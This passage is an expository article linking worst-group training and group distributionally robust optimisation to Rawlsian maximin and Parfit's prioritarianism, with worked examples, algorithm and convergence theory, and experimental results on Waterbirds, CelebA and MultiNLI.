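# Worst-group and distributionally robust training as technical prioritarianism

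## Average loss, maximin and priority to the worse off

Worst-group training is a family of machine-learning methods that fit a model to the people or cases it performs worst on. Training more commonly fits a model to the average case, and a good average can hide bad results for a few. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of speech recognisers, which have high overall accuracy but make systematically more errors on minority accents. It lists similar findings for face recognition, language identification and video captioning. The best-known remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

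These methods resemble a family of positions in moral philosophy on which the worst off have a special claim to improvement. The positions differ over how strong that claim is and how much everyone else should give up to meet it.

### What the average counts

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a voice recording or a loan application, and returns a prediction. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on one example. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the mean loss is the error rate. A model's risk is its expected loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so developers usually choose the model with the lowest mean loss on their training data. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or, more plainly, average-loss training.

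Now divide the $n$ training examples into groups, for instance by accent. Let $\ell_i(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on example $i$, let $n_g$ be the number of examples in group $g$, let $p_g = n_g/n$ be the group's share, and let $L_g(f)$ be its mean loss. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(f) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i(f) \;=\; \sum_g p_g\,L_g(f).$$

Each group contributes $p_g L_g$ to the average loss, so if a group's loss falls by one point, the average falls by $p_g$ points. For a minority of 10%, that is a tenth of a point. The same improvement for the other 90% lowers the average nine times as much.

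Suppose a developer is choosing among four models for users who are split into a majority group (90%) and a minority group (10%). The numbers are invented. The column of squares gives each group's squared error rate, weighted by the group's share of users.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Weighted sum of squared errors | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 93.6 | 30% |
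| B | 6% | 12% | 6.6% | 46.8 | 12% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 12% | 144 | 12% |
| D | 11% | 11.5% | 11.05% | 122.1 | 11.5% |

A developer who minimises the average chooses A, which makes errors for nearly a third of the minority. Moving to B would cut the minority's error rate by 18 points and raise the majority's by 4, but weighted by population share, the gain is 1.8 points and the loss is 3.6. The choice depends on the groups' relative sizes, because if the minority were 20% of users, B would have the lower average (7.2% against 7.6%), even though no user's chance of an error under A or B had changed.

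Each group's share of the data can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service with two groups of 1,000 users, who left in proportion to the errors they encountered. At first, average-loss training gave both groups similar, high accuracy. Then chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, each retraining favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data.

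### Utilitarianism

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that optimising an unweighted average such as accuracy already takes a moral position on how value should be distributed, even though the average can seem neutral. Welfare economists call this position utilitarian welfare.

Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, $\sum_i u_i$. With a fixed population, the average gives the same ranking. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) regards Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* as perhaps the clearest statement of the classical doctrine. He finds it striking that, under this doctrine, the way the sum is spread among individuals matters only indirectly. He computes a society's average utility by multiplying the prospects of each social position by the fraction of people who hold it, then adding the results. This calculation has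 the same form as $\sum_g p_g L_g$, with well-being in place of loss.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, treats each person's loss as that person's disutility, so the model with the lowest total loss is the best by utilitarian standards. Rigobon does not consider this model unfair, because its designer has given every individual's needs equal weight. On this reading, much of what researchers describe as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a conflict between two conceptions of fairness.

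### Maximin, leximin and the difference principle

Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome. For people, this means maximising $\min_i u_i$, and for groups with losses, it means minimising $\max_g L_g(f)$. A developer who follows maximin picks D, where the worst group's error is 11.5%.

Maximin comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) traces it to Abraham Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945. Rawls illustrates it with three gambles. The first ranges from a $700 loss to a $1,200 gain, the second from an $800 loss to a $1,400 gain, and the third from a $500 gain to an $800 gain. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so someone who follows it takes the third gamble even though its best outcome is the smallest.

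Maximin ranks B and C as equally good because both have a worst-group error of 12%, although C doubles the majority's errors and helps nobody (philosophers call such a change levelling down). Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off group, then the third, and so on, so it ranks B above C. Rawls stated this rule as a "lexical" version of his own principle, citing Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He doubted that it would matter much in practice, because he expected any large gain to the better-off to leave some way of helping those at the bottom.

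Rawls's difference principle requires that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". It is much narrower than maximin, though machine-learning papers often treat the two as synonyms. It applies to a society's basic institutions, takes second place to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and compares people by their share of "primary goods" such as income and wealth. Rawls avoided the name "maximin" for it, partly because the name suggests that the argument rests on an extreme aversion to risk.

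Rawls used the maximin rule as a heuristic, describing his principles as those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy will assign that person's place. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports that he later denied the rule alone could justify the difference principle. Some rival conceptions also protect basic liberties and guarantee a decent minimum. A person choosing between the difference principle and those rivals no longer faces an intolerable outcome, so the reason for considering only the worst outcome no longer applies.

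Hashimoto and colleagues describe their method as a direct instantiation of Rawls's theory, with predictive accuracy as the resource to allocate. Rigobon, more cautiously, calls his account of Rawls greatly simplified. He assumes that the prior requirements of liberty and opportunity are met, but acknowledges that in actual societies they may not be.

### Priority, and its extreme case

Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) begins with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the suburbs would benefit the healthy child more than moving to the city would benefit the other. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the second child, and he took this judgment to express a belief in equality. Parfit argued that it could instead express what he called the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people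 are." Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism.

Two features distinguish the priority view. First, it concerns people's absolute levels and doesn't compare people with each other. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Second, it counts everyone's benefits, so a large enough gain to the better-off can outweigh a smaller gain to the worse-off. How large the gain must be is a matter of judgement, and Parfit offered no formula for it.

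Prioritarians usually express their view as maximising $\sum_i w(u_i)$, where $w$ always rises, but more slowly the better off a person already is. A developer working with losses instead minimises $\sum_g p_g\,\varphi(L_g)$, where $\varphi$ rises more steeply as the loss grows. If $\varphi$ squares the loss, a small cut in error for someone in a group with 30% error counts fifteen times as much as an equal cut for someone in a group with 2% error. In the example, squaring changes the choice from A to B but falls far short of changing it to D.

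Rawls compared these views on a graph with one person's level on each axis and lines joining the points that are equally good. A utilitarian's lines are straight, since a unit gained by one person offsets a unit lost by the other. The difference principle's lines are right angles, since a gain to the better-off person alone makes no difference. Smooth curves fall between these two shapes, and Rawls described them as less egalitarian than his own view and perhaps more plausible at first sight. A prioritarian's lines are curves of this kind, and they get closer to right angles as the priority given to the worse off increases.

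Maximin is thus the limit of priority to the worse off. Parfit says much the same of the difference principle, which he calls an "extreme version" of the Priority View because it gives the worst-off *absolute* priority. If we replace the squares in the four-model example with higher and higher powers, B remains the best choice up to the 29th power, and D overtakes it only at the 30th.

Calling worst-group training "prioritarian" is therefore loose. At the limit, gains to anyone outside the worst-off group count for nothing, whereas the Priority View counts them. In a population of 2,000, replacing B with D prevents one error for the minority and adds ninety for the majority. Almost anyone who holds the Priority View would stay with B. Cousins makes the general point that the worst-case rule, unlike milder ones, approves any transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one, however much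 is lost in the transfer.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two principles. Its maximin criterion considers only the worst-off group's expected utility, while its prioritarian criterion multiplies that utility by a weight $k$ greater than 1 and adds the better-off group's. If error is treated as negative utility, a developer would need a $k$ above 10 to prefer D to B. The prioritarian criterion only approximates Parfit's view, because $k$ applies to whichever group is worse off and is the same whether that group's error is 30% or 3%. For Parfit, the urgency depends on how badly off the group is in absolute terms.

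Rawls knew the objection that the comparison between B and D illustrates. He wrote that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-placed another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied in part that such choices do not arise in real cases, because the fortunes of different classes are too closely linked in a society with equal liberties, open positions and a competitive economy. This argument is about institutions, so it does not show that developers choosing among candidate models never face a choice like the one between B and D. Whether they do is an empirical question.

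### Where the correspondence can fail

Reading worst-group training as a moral principle means putting loss in place of disadvantage, a group in place of a person, and a training objective in place of the principle itself. Each substitution can go wrong because of the choice of groups, the measure, or the setting.

Moral principles about the worst-off mostly concern individual people. Rigobon describes minimising the highest group loss as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, so a group with an acceptable average may still contain people for whom the model is nearly always wrong. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) addresses this by applying maximin to individuals' expected utilities, and examines the worst-off 5% of the population and of each group. Rigobon considers minimising the largest single loss closer to Rawls's thought, but the result then depends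 on the examples that are hardest to predict, which a data scientist would ordinarily discard as noise. Rawls also had trouble defining the worst-off. He suggested counting as least advantaged either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone below half the median, and admitted that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

Parfit's argument requires a scale on which each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient. Without one, it makes no sense to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Error rates don't guarantee this, since a misheard word and a wrongly refused loan each count as one error. A prediction may also not be a benefit. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) separates the prediction from the decision that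 follows it. An employment agency may predict who will still be out of work in six months, and must then decide who gets a place on a support programme. Priority to the worse off applies to who gets the places, and an agency with equally accurate predictions for every group could still give them to the people who need them least. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) raises a related doubt, that the difference principle is about allocating goods, whereas low accuracy for a subgroup looks more like a harm of under-representation.

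Rawls thought maximin a poor guide to most choices under uncertainty. He argued that it becomes plausible when the chooser cannot estimate the likelihoods, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes that one can hardly accept. A developer with labelled groups can usually estimate the likelihoods, because they are the shares $p_g$, unless the developer does not know what mix of people will use the model after release. That uncertainty is a good reason to guard against the worst mix, but the reason concerns robustness, which Cousins cautions is deeply related to fairness but not the same. Whether an outcome is unacceptable depends on the application, since a 30% error rate is a nuisance in text autocomplete but a disaster in disease screening.

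## Group distributionally robust optimisation: the objective and how it is trained

Group DRO trains a model for the worst mix of groups it could be used on after release, because the actual mix is uncertain. This worst mix consists of a single group.

### From a set of distributions to the worst group

Average-loss training assumes that future cases will look like the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops that assumption. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might face, and training minimises the highest expected loss over the set:

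$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $z$ for an example. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) illustrates the idea with inventory management. A company's records contain few periods of high demand, but running short of stock during one can be extremely costly, so it makes sense to plan for such periods to be more common than they are in the records.

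The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ matters a great deal, because a very broad set includes distributions that would never occur, and a model trained against them is too pessimistic. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keep the set realistic by building it from known groups. If the groups have distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, then $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ with non-negative weights $q_g$ that sum to 1. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses $L_g(\theta)$, so the problem becomes

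$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. With group losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weighted average is 0.6 with equal weights, 0.92 with a weight of 0.9 on the second group, and 1.0 with a weight of 1 on that group.

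A developer who cares only about robustness to an unknown mix of groups therefore minimises the same quantity as one who applies maximin to groups. The population shares $p_g$, which set each group's weight in average-loss training, do not appear in this objective.

The groups need not be groups of people. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by combining the label the model must predict with a feature that could mislead it. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that relies on the background can do well on average but will fail on waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images. In their second dataset, of celebrity faces, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. Maximin over the Waterbirds groups gives priority to a category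 of image, and nobody is worse off when the model misclassifies one. For both datasets, the developer needs a group label for every training example, but the model does not receive group labels when it is in use.

### A game between the model and the weights

The version of the objective with weights $q$ leads to a training algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues treat it as a game in which one player picks the parameters $\theta$ to lower $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ and an adversary picks $q$ to raise it. The adversary is only a rule for updating $m$ numbers. If every step could use all the training data, the algorithm would run as follows:

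1. Give every group the weight $q_g = 1/m$.
2. Compute each group's loss $L_g(\theta)$.
3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g(\theta))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and divide all the weights by their total so that they again sum to 1.
4. Change the parameters by a small step that lowers the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$, and return to step 2.

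Step 3 is exponentiated-gradient ascent. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g$, so a group's weight grows faster the higher its loss. The step multiplies each weight, where ordinary gradient ascent would add to it, and this keeps every weight positive.

If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal weights and $\eta_q = 1$, the multipliers are $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, which turn the weights of 0.5 into 0.61 and 1.36. Dividing by their total of 1.97 gives 0.31 and 0.69. The next parameter step therefore weights the second group's gradient more than twice as heavily as the first's. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.17 and 0.83 after a second round, and the second group would have 98% of the weight after five.

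After several rounds, a group's weight is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{the sum of its losses so far})$. Because this sum includes past rounds, a group's weight falls only gradually once the model begins to perform well on it. An earlier group DRO algorithm instead picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found that algorithm unstable in some settings, and attribute their own version's stability to its gradual updates.

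Computing every group's loss at every step is too slow for large datasets, so the proposed algorithm uses samples. At each step it picks a group uniformly at random and draws one example from that group. It multiplies only that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example, and then renormalises all the weights. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight. In practice, the algorithm uses small batches instead of single examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

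A single sampled step can move the weights the wrong way. Suppose the better-served group is sampled in the two-group case, with a loss of 0.2. Its weight rises from 0.50 to 0.55 because the update does not use the other group's loss. The weight shifts toward the group with the higher loss only over many draws.

Uniform sampling is also inefficient because many draws land on groups with tiny weights and hardly change the model. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, draw the group according to $q$. The parameter step then needs no scaling, because groups with high weights already come up more often. In the weight update, they divide the loss by the group's probability of being drawn, so a rarely drawn group gets a correspondingly larger update when it is drawn.

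*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes a version closer to everyday practice, which updates the group weights only every few steps. Batches are drawn from the whole dataset, and each example's gradient is multiplied by $q_g N/n_g$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $n_g$ is the size of the group. Under equal weights, the gradient for each picture of a waterbird on land would be multiplied by about 21. A batch may contain few such pictures or none, which makes the updates for a small group noisy. The alternative is to sample the examples in each batch from the groups in proportion to the group weights.

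### The convergence guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the parameters over all $T$ steps, which they write $\bar\theta$. Its error $\varepsilon_T$ is its worst-group loss minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters achieve. The expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}},$$

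where $B_\Theta$ is an upper limit on the size of the parameter vector, $B_\nabla$ on the steepness of the loss, and $B_\ell$ on the loss itself. The proof assumes that these limits exist, that the loss is never negative, and that both the loss and the set of allowed parameters are convex. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps, although this is a worst-case figure and real problems may need far fewer.

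Soma and colleagues explain such guarantees through regret, which is how much worse a player did on average than the best fixed choice would have done against the same moves by the opponent. Write $L(\theta, q)$ for the weighted loss, and let $r_\theta$ and $r_q$ be the two players' average regrets. Adding them cancels the losses that the players actually incurred and leaves

$$\max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L(\theta_t, q) \;-\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L(\theta, q_t) \;=\; r_\theta + r_q.$$

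By convexity, the loss of the averaged parameters is at most the average of the losses, so the worst-group loss of $\bar\theta$ is no higher than the first term. The second term is the lowest loss under the averaged weights, which is at most the optimal worst-group loss because a weighted average of group losses never exceeds the largest one. So the worst-group loss of $\bar\theta$ is within $r_\theta + r_q$ of the optimum, and the average regret of both update rules shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

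Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the guarantee does not cover the models for which Sagawa and colleagues designed the algorithm. They report only that it behaved well in their experiments. Later theory has not extended the guarantee to these models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to language models but proves its regret result for an idealised convex case. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) proves convergence for a model with one artificial neuron.

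Even in the convex case, solving the game to high precision is slow. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) points out that game-based methods still need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations when every group's loss is smooth, although smoothness speeds up ordinary convex optimisation.

### How many examples the guarantee takes

Each step of the sampled algorithm uses a new example, so the bound on steps is also a bound on data, about $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, reduce this to $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$, for instance by drawing one example from every group at each step. Soma and colleagues had shown that any algorithm needs at least about $m/\varepsilon^2$. They had also published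 a faster algorithm, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues found an error in how its analysis treats the dependence between successive steps.

These bounds hold the difficulty of the learning task constant. Bounds from multi-distribution learning theory include it as the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible way. Learning a single group to within $\varepsilon$ of the best available model takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning $m$ groups from equal samples fixed in advance takes about $dm/\varepsilon^2$.

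*The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the optimal number of examples as an open problem. Within months, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gave an algorithm that needs about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the known lower bound, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) independently came close to the same figure. With $d = 1{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, learning one group takes 400,000 examples. Protecting the worst of all 100 groups takes 440,000, only 10% more, whereas equal samples fixed in advance would take 40 million.

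The low figure requires an algorithm that can request more data from whichever group proves difficult, because nobody knows beforehand which one that will be. The algorithm also returns a randomised model, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues show that if the algorithm must return a single classifier from the original set, some problems again require about $dm/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

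Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study how many rounds of data collection are necessary, because collecting data in response to earlier results is slow. They first assume that some available model is perfect for every group. In each round, their algorithm trains a classifier on the current mix of groups, tests it on every group, and raises the weights of the groups it fails. The final model takes a majority vote of the classifiers. Three rounds are enough to reduce the factor $m$ in the number of examples to about $\sqrt{m}$. If no available model is perfect for every group, about $\sqrt{m}$ rounds are enough to learn with the optimal number of examples.

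Learning many groups takes more examples when labels are noisy. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, assume that one classifier is best for all groups but that each label may be wrong with some probability below one half. A single group then takes only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, or 20,000 with the numbers above. With many groups, the learner must also check that its classifier is close to the best on each one. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this means telling an error rate of 25% from one of 30%, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2 = 400$ examples per group. The hundred checks take 40,000 examples, twice as many as the learning itself. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that these extra examples are unavoidable unless learning each group separately takes fewer examples overall.

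Much of this theory assumes that more data can be sampled as needed, but Waterbirds is a fixed dataset with only 56 images in its smallest group. For fixed group sizes, Zhang, Bai and colleagues give a method in which the error for a group of $n_g$ examples falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, about as fast as if a separate model were trained on that group. This holds until a group is larger than the square of the smallest group's size. The guarantee for a small group in a fixed dataset is therefore still weak, whatever weight the algorithm gives the group.

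### When reweighted data give the same model

The algorithm ends with a set of group weights, which suggests a shortcut. A developer could choose good weights at the start and run ordinary training on reweighted data. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact (closed and bounded). Under those conditions it makes no difference whether the model or the adversary moves first:

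$$\min_\theta \max_q L(\theta, q) \;=\; \max_q \min_\theta L(\theta, q).$$

If $q^*$ is the adversary's best choice on the right-hand side, the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary average loss on data weighted by $q^*$.

An invented example shows why $q^*$ is hard to guess. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the group losses are $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$, and the second group makes up 10% of the data.

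| Training | Weights | $\theta$ | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Equal group weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Giving both groups equal weight, a common remedy for imbalanced data, makes the majority the worst-off group. The right weights depend on how each group's loss responds to the parameters, so they cannot be determined from group sizes alone. Finding them means solving the adversary's side of the robust problem, and Sagawa and colleagues therefore conclude that reweighting is no easier than group DRO. In their experiments, equal weighting came close to group DRO on two tasks and failed on the third.

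It can still be useful to solve the robust problem once on a small scale and reuse the weights. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) ran group DRO on a language model with 280 million parameters, using sources of text such as Wikipedia and books as the groups. It then resampled the data with the resulting weights and trained a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way, which reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. No theorem guarantees that weights found with one network suit another. *DoReMi* also used the worst-case objective as a means of improving overall performance.

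Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. These numbers arise, for example, if model X has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, model Y has losses of 1 and 0, and a compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on both. The compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 under any weights. Whichever of X and Y does well on the more heavily weighted point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so ordinary training on reweighted data always produces X or Y.

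On Rawls's graph, which has one party's level on each axis, changing the weights tilts the utilitarian's straight lines, but these can only touch the boundary of what is achievable where it bulges outward. The compromise lies in a dent in the boundary, which the right angles of maximin can reach. In the convex case, then, maximin over groups selects the same model as a utilitarian sum with suitable weights, but this does not hold in general. A developer could also toss a coin between X and Y for each prediction. Both points would then have an expected loss of 0.5, which is lower than under the compromise, although one of them would have a loss of 1 each time.

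### What remains for the developer to decide

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a weaker equivalence that also holds for neural networks if the group losses are differentiable. At any local minimum of the worst-group loss, some weighting of the groups makes the gradient of the weighted loss zero. If no such weighting existed, a small change to the parameters would lower every group's loss, so the point would not be a local minimum.

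However, a zero gradient can also mark a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give the example of two groups with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny multiple of $w^2$ added. The larger loss is lowest at $w = 0$, but the equally weighted average has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on the balanced data would move away from the robust solution. They suspect very large networks seldom run into this problem, but say more evidence is needed.

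Their converse result has more bearing on fairness. It concerns a calibrated objective,

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\theta) - r_g\big),$$

in which the developer subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before comparing the groups. Słowik and Bottou prove that a local minimum of any weighted average loss is also a local minimum of this objective, if each $r_g$ equals the loss that the group has there. The four models introduced earlier show how much freedom this leaves. Average-loss training selects model A. If the constants are A's own error rates, 2% for the majority and 30% for the minority, the calibrated worst-group objective selects A as well, because every other model exceeds the majority's constant. With constants of zero it selects D, the maximin choice.

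If the constants are left at zero, a group whose loss is high under every model, perhaps because its images come from bad cameras, will determine the objective by itself. Training will then greatly worsen performance for everyone else if doing so gives that group a small gain. To avoid this, Słowik and Bottou suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the group could have with a model to itself. If we approximate this with the best result for each group among the four models, the constants are 2% and 11.5%. The objective then selects B, whose largest shortfall is 4 points, compared with 9 for D and 18.5 for A.

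A calibrated objective therefore gives priority to the group furthest from its own best achievable result, which is a different moral idea from priority to the worse off. A group with poor images and a 30% error rate has no claim to priority under the calibrated objective if 30% is the best that any model can do for it. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, in the noisy-label setting, matching each group's own unknown optimum can also require more examples than matching the best worst-case error.

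Researchers have long argued over whether bias in machine learning is a problem of data or of algorithms. Słowik and Bottou's theorems give some support to the first view, since a well-chosen training set can replace group DRO, with the exceptions above. But the right training set changes with the loss function and the constants, so no single dataset is unbiased for all purposes. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO "merely displaces" the difficulty into the way the developer sets up the problem. A companion paper, *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (Słowik, Bottou and colleagues, 2022), calls neither method a complete solution. It suggests that developers may do better to specify acceptable differences between groups with constants than with weights, because a group's best achievable loss gives them a reference point.

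Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to first train a separate model for each group and decide whether the results are acceptable. If they are not, group DRO cannot help, because no shared model of the same kind will do better for a group than a model trained for that group alone. The developer should instead find out why the model fails there, for example because it has too little data. If the results are acceptable, calibrated group DRO can combine them into one system. The developer should then release it on a trial basis and examine the cases it handles worst, in case they reveal a group that nobody had listed.

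## What worst-group training achieves in experiments

Group DRO lowers the worst group's loss on the training data, but developers want good results on new data. Theory does little to predict how neural networks will perform on it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on a few public datasets.

### Three datasets with a misleading cue

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most training examples but has nothing to do with what makes an answer correct. Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets that each contain one. In Waterbirds, a model can classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

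CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model must predict whether the person has blond hair. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a male face is strong evidence that the person isn't blond. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model must predict whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. One exception pairs a statement that the postal service cost about $36 in 1988 with a statement that it cost citizens almost nothing, which doesn't contradict the first.

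The groups are again the combinations of answer and cue.

| Dataset | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group | Size of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | Second sentence follows, with a negation | 1,521 (0.7%) |

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Because Waterbirds is artificial, its makers could split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the test set. *SAGE* (2026) lists 642 test images of waterbirds on land, enough for a fairly stable estimate. Average accuracy on Waterbirds is weighted by each group's share of the training data, so it still reflects that data's skewed mix.

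### When the model already fits every training example

Sagawa and colleagues started with ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both pretrained on large general datasets. They first trained these networks to convergence, until accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect. On CelebA, group DRO then reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on new images, the same as average-loss training.

A model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both the average and the worst group, and the two objectives no longer conflict. Group weights then have almost no effect, because they multiply gradients that are close to zero. The CelebA model classified every blond man in the training data correctly but still failed on most new ones. Its problem was overfitting, which reweighting the training loss could not fix.

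Regularisation techniques stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two. The first was a penalty on large parameters, which they made 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting. The second was early stopping, which for the image datasets meant training for one pass through the data instead of the 50 or 300 they had used before.

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds: average loss | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: average loss | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: average loss | MultiNLI: group DRO |
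|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation helped group DRO a great deal, but on the image datasets it made average-loss training worse. A model that can no longer fit everything has to give something up, and average-loss training gives up the rare group. Group DRO is useful once there is a real conflict over whose training errors to accept. (Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI.)

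The Waterbirds result at convergence doesn't quite fit this account, since group DRO was already 17 points ahead with perfect training accuracy. Many models can fit the same training data perfectly, and the group weights may affect which one training reaches. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI but not of Waterbirds.

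### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, while for the largest group the gap was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term for group size to the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big).$$

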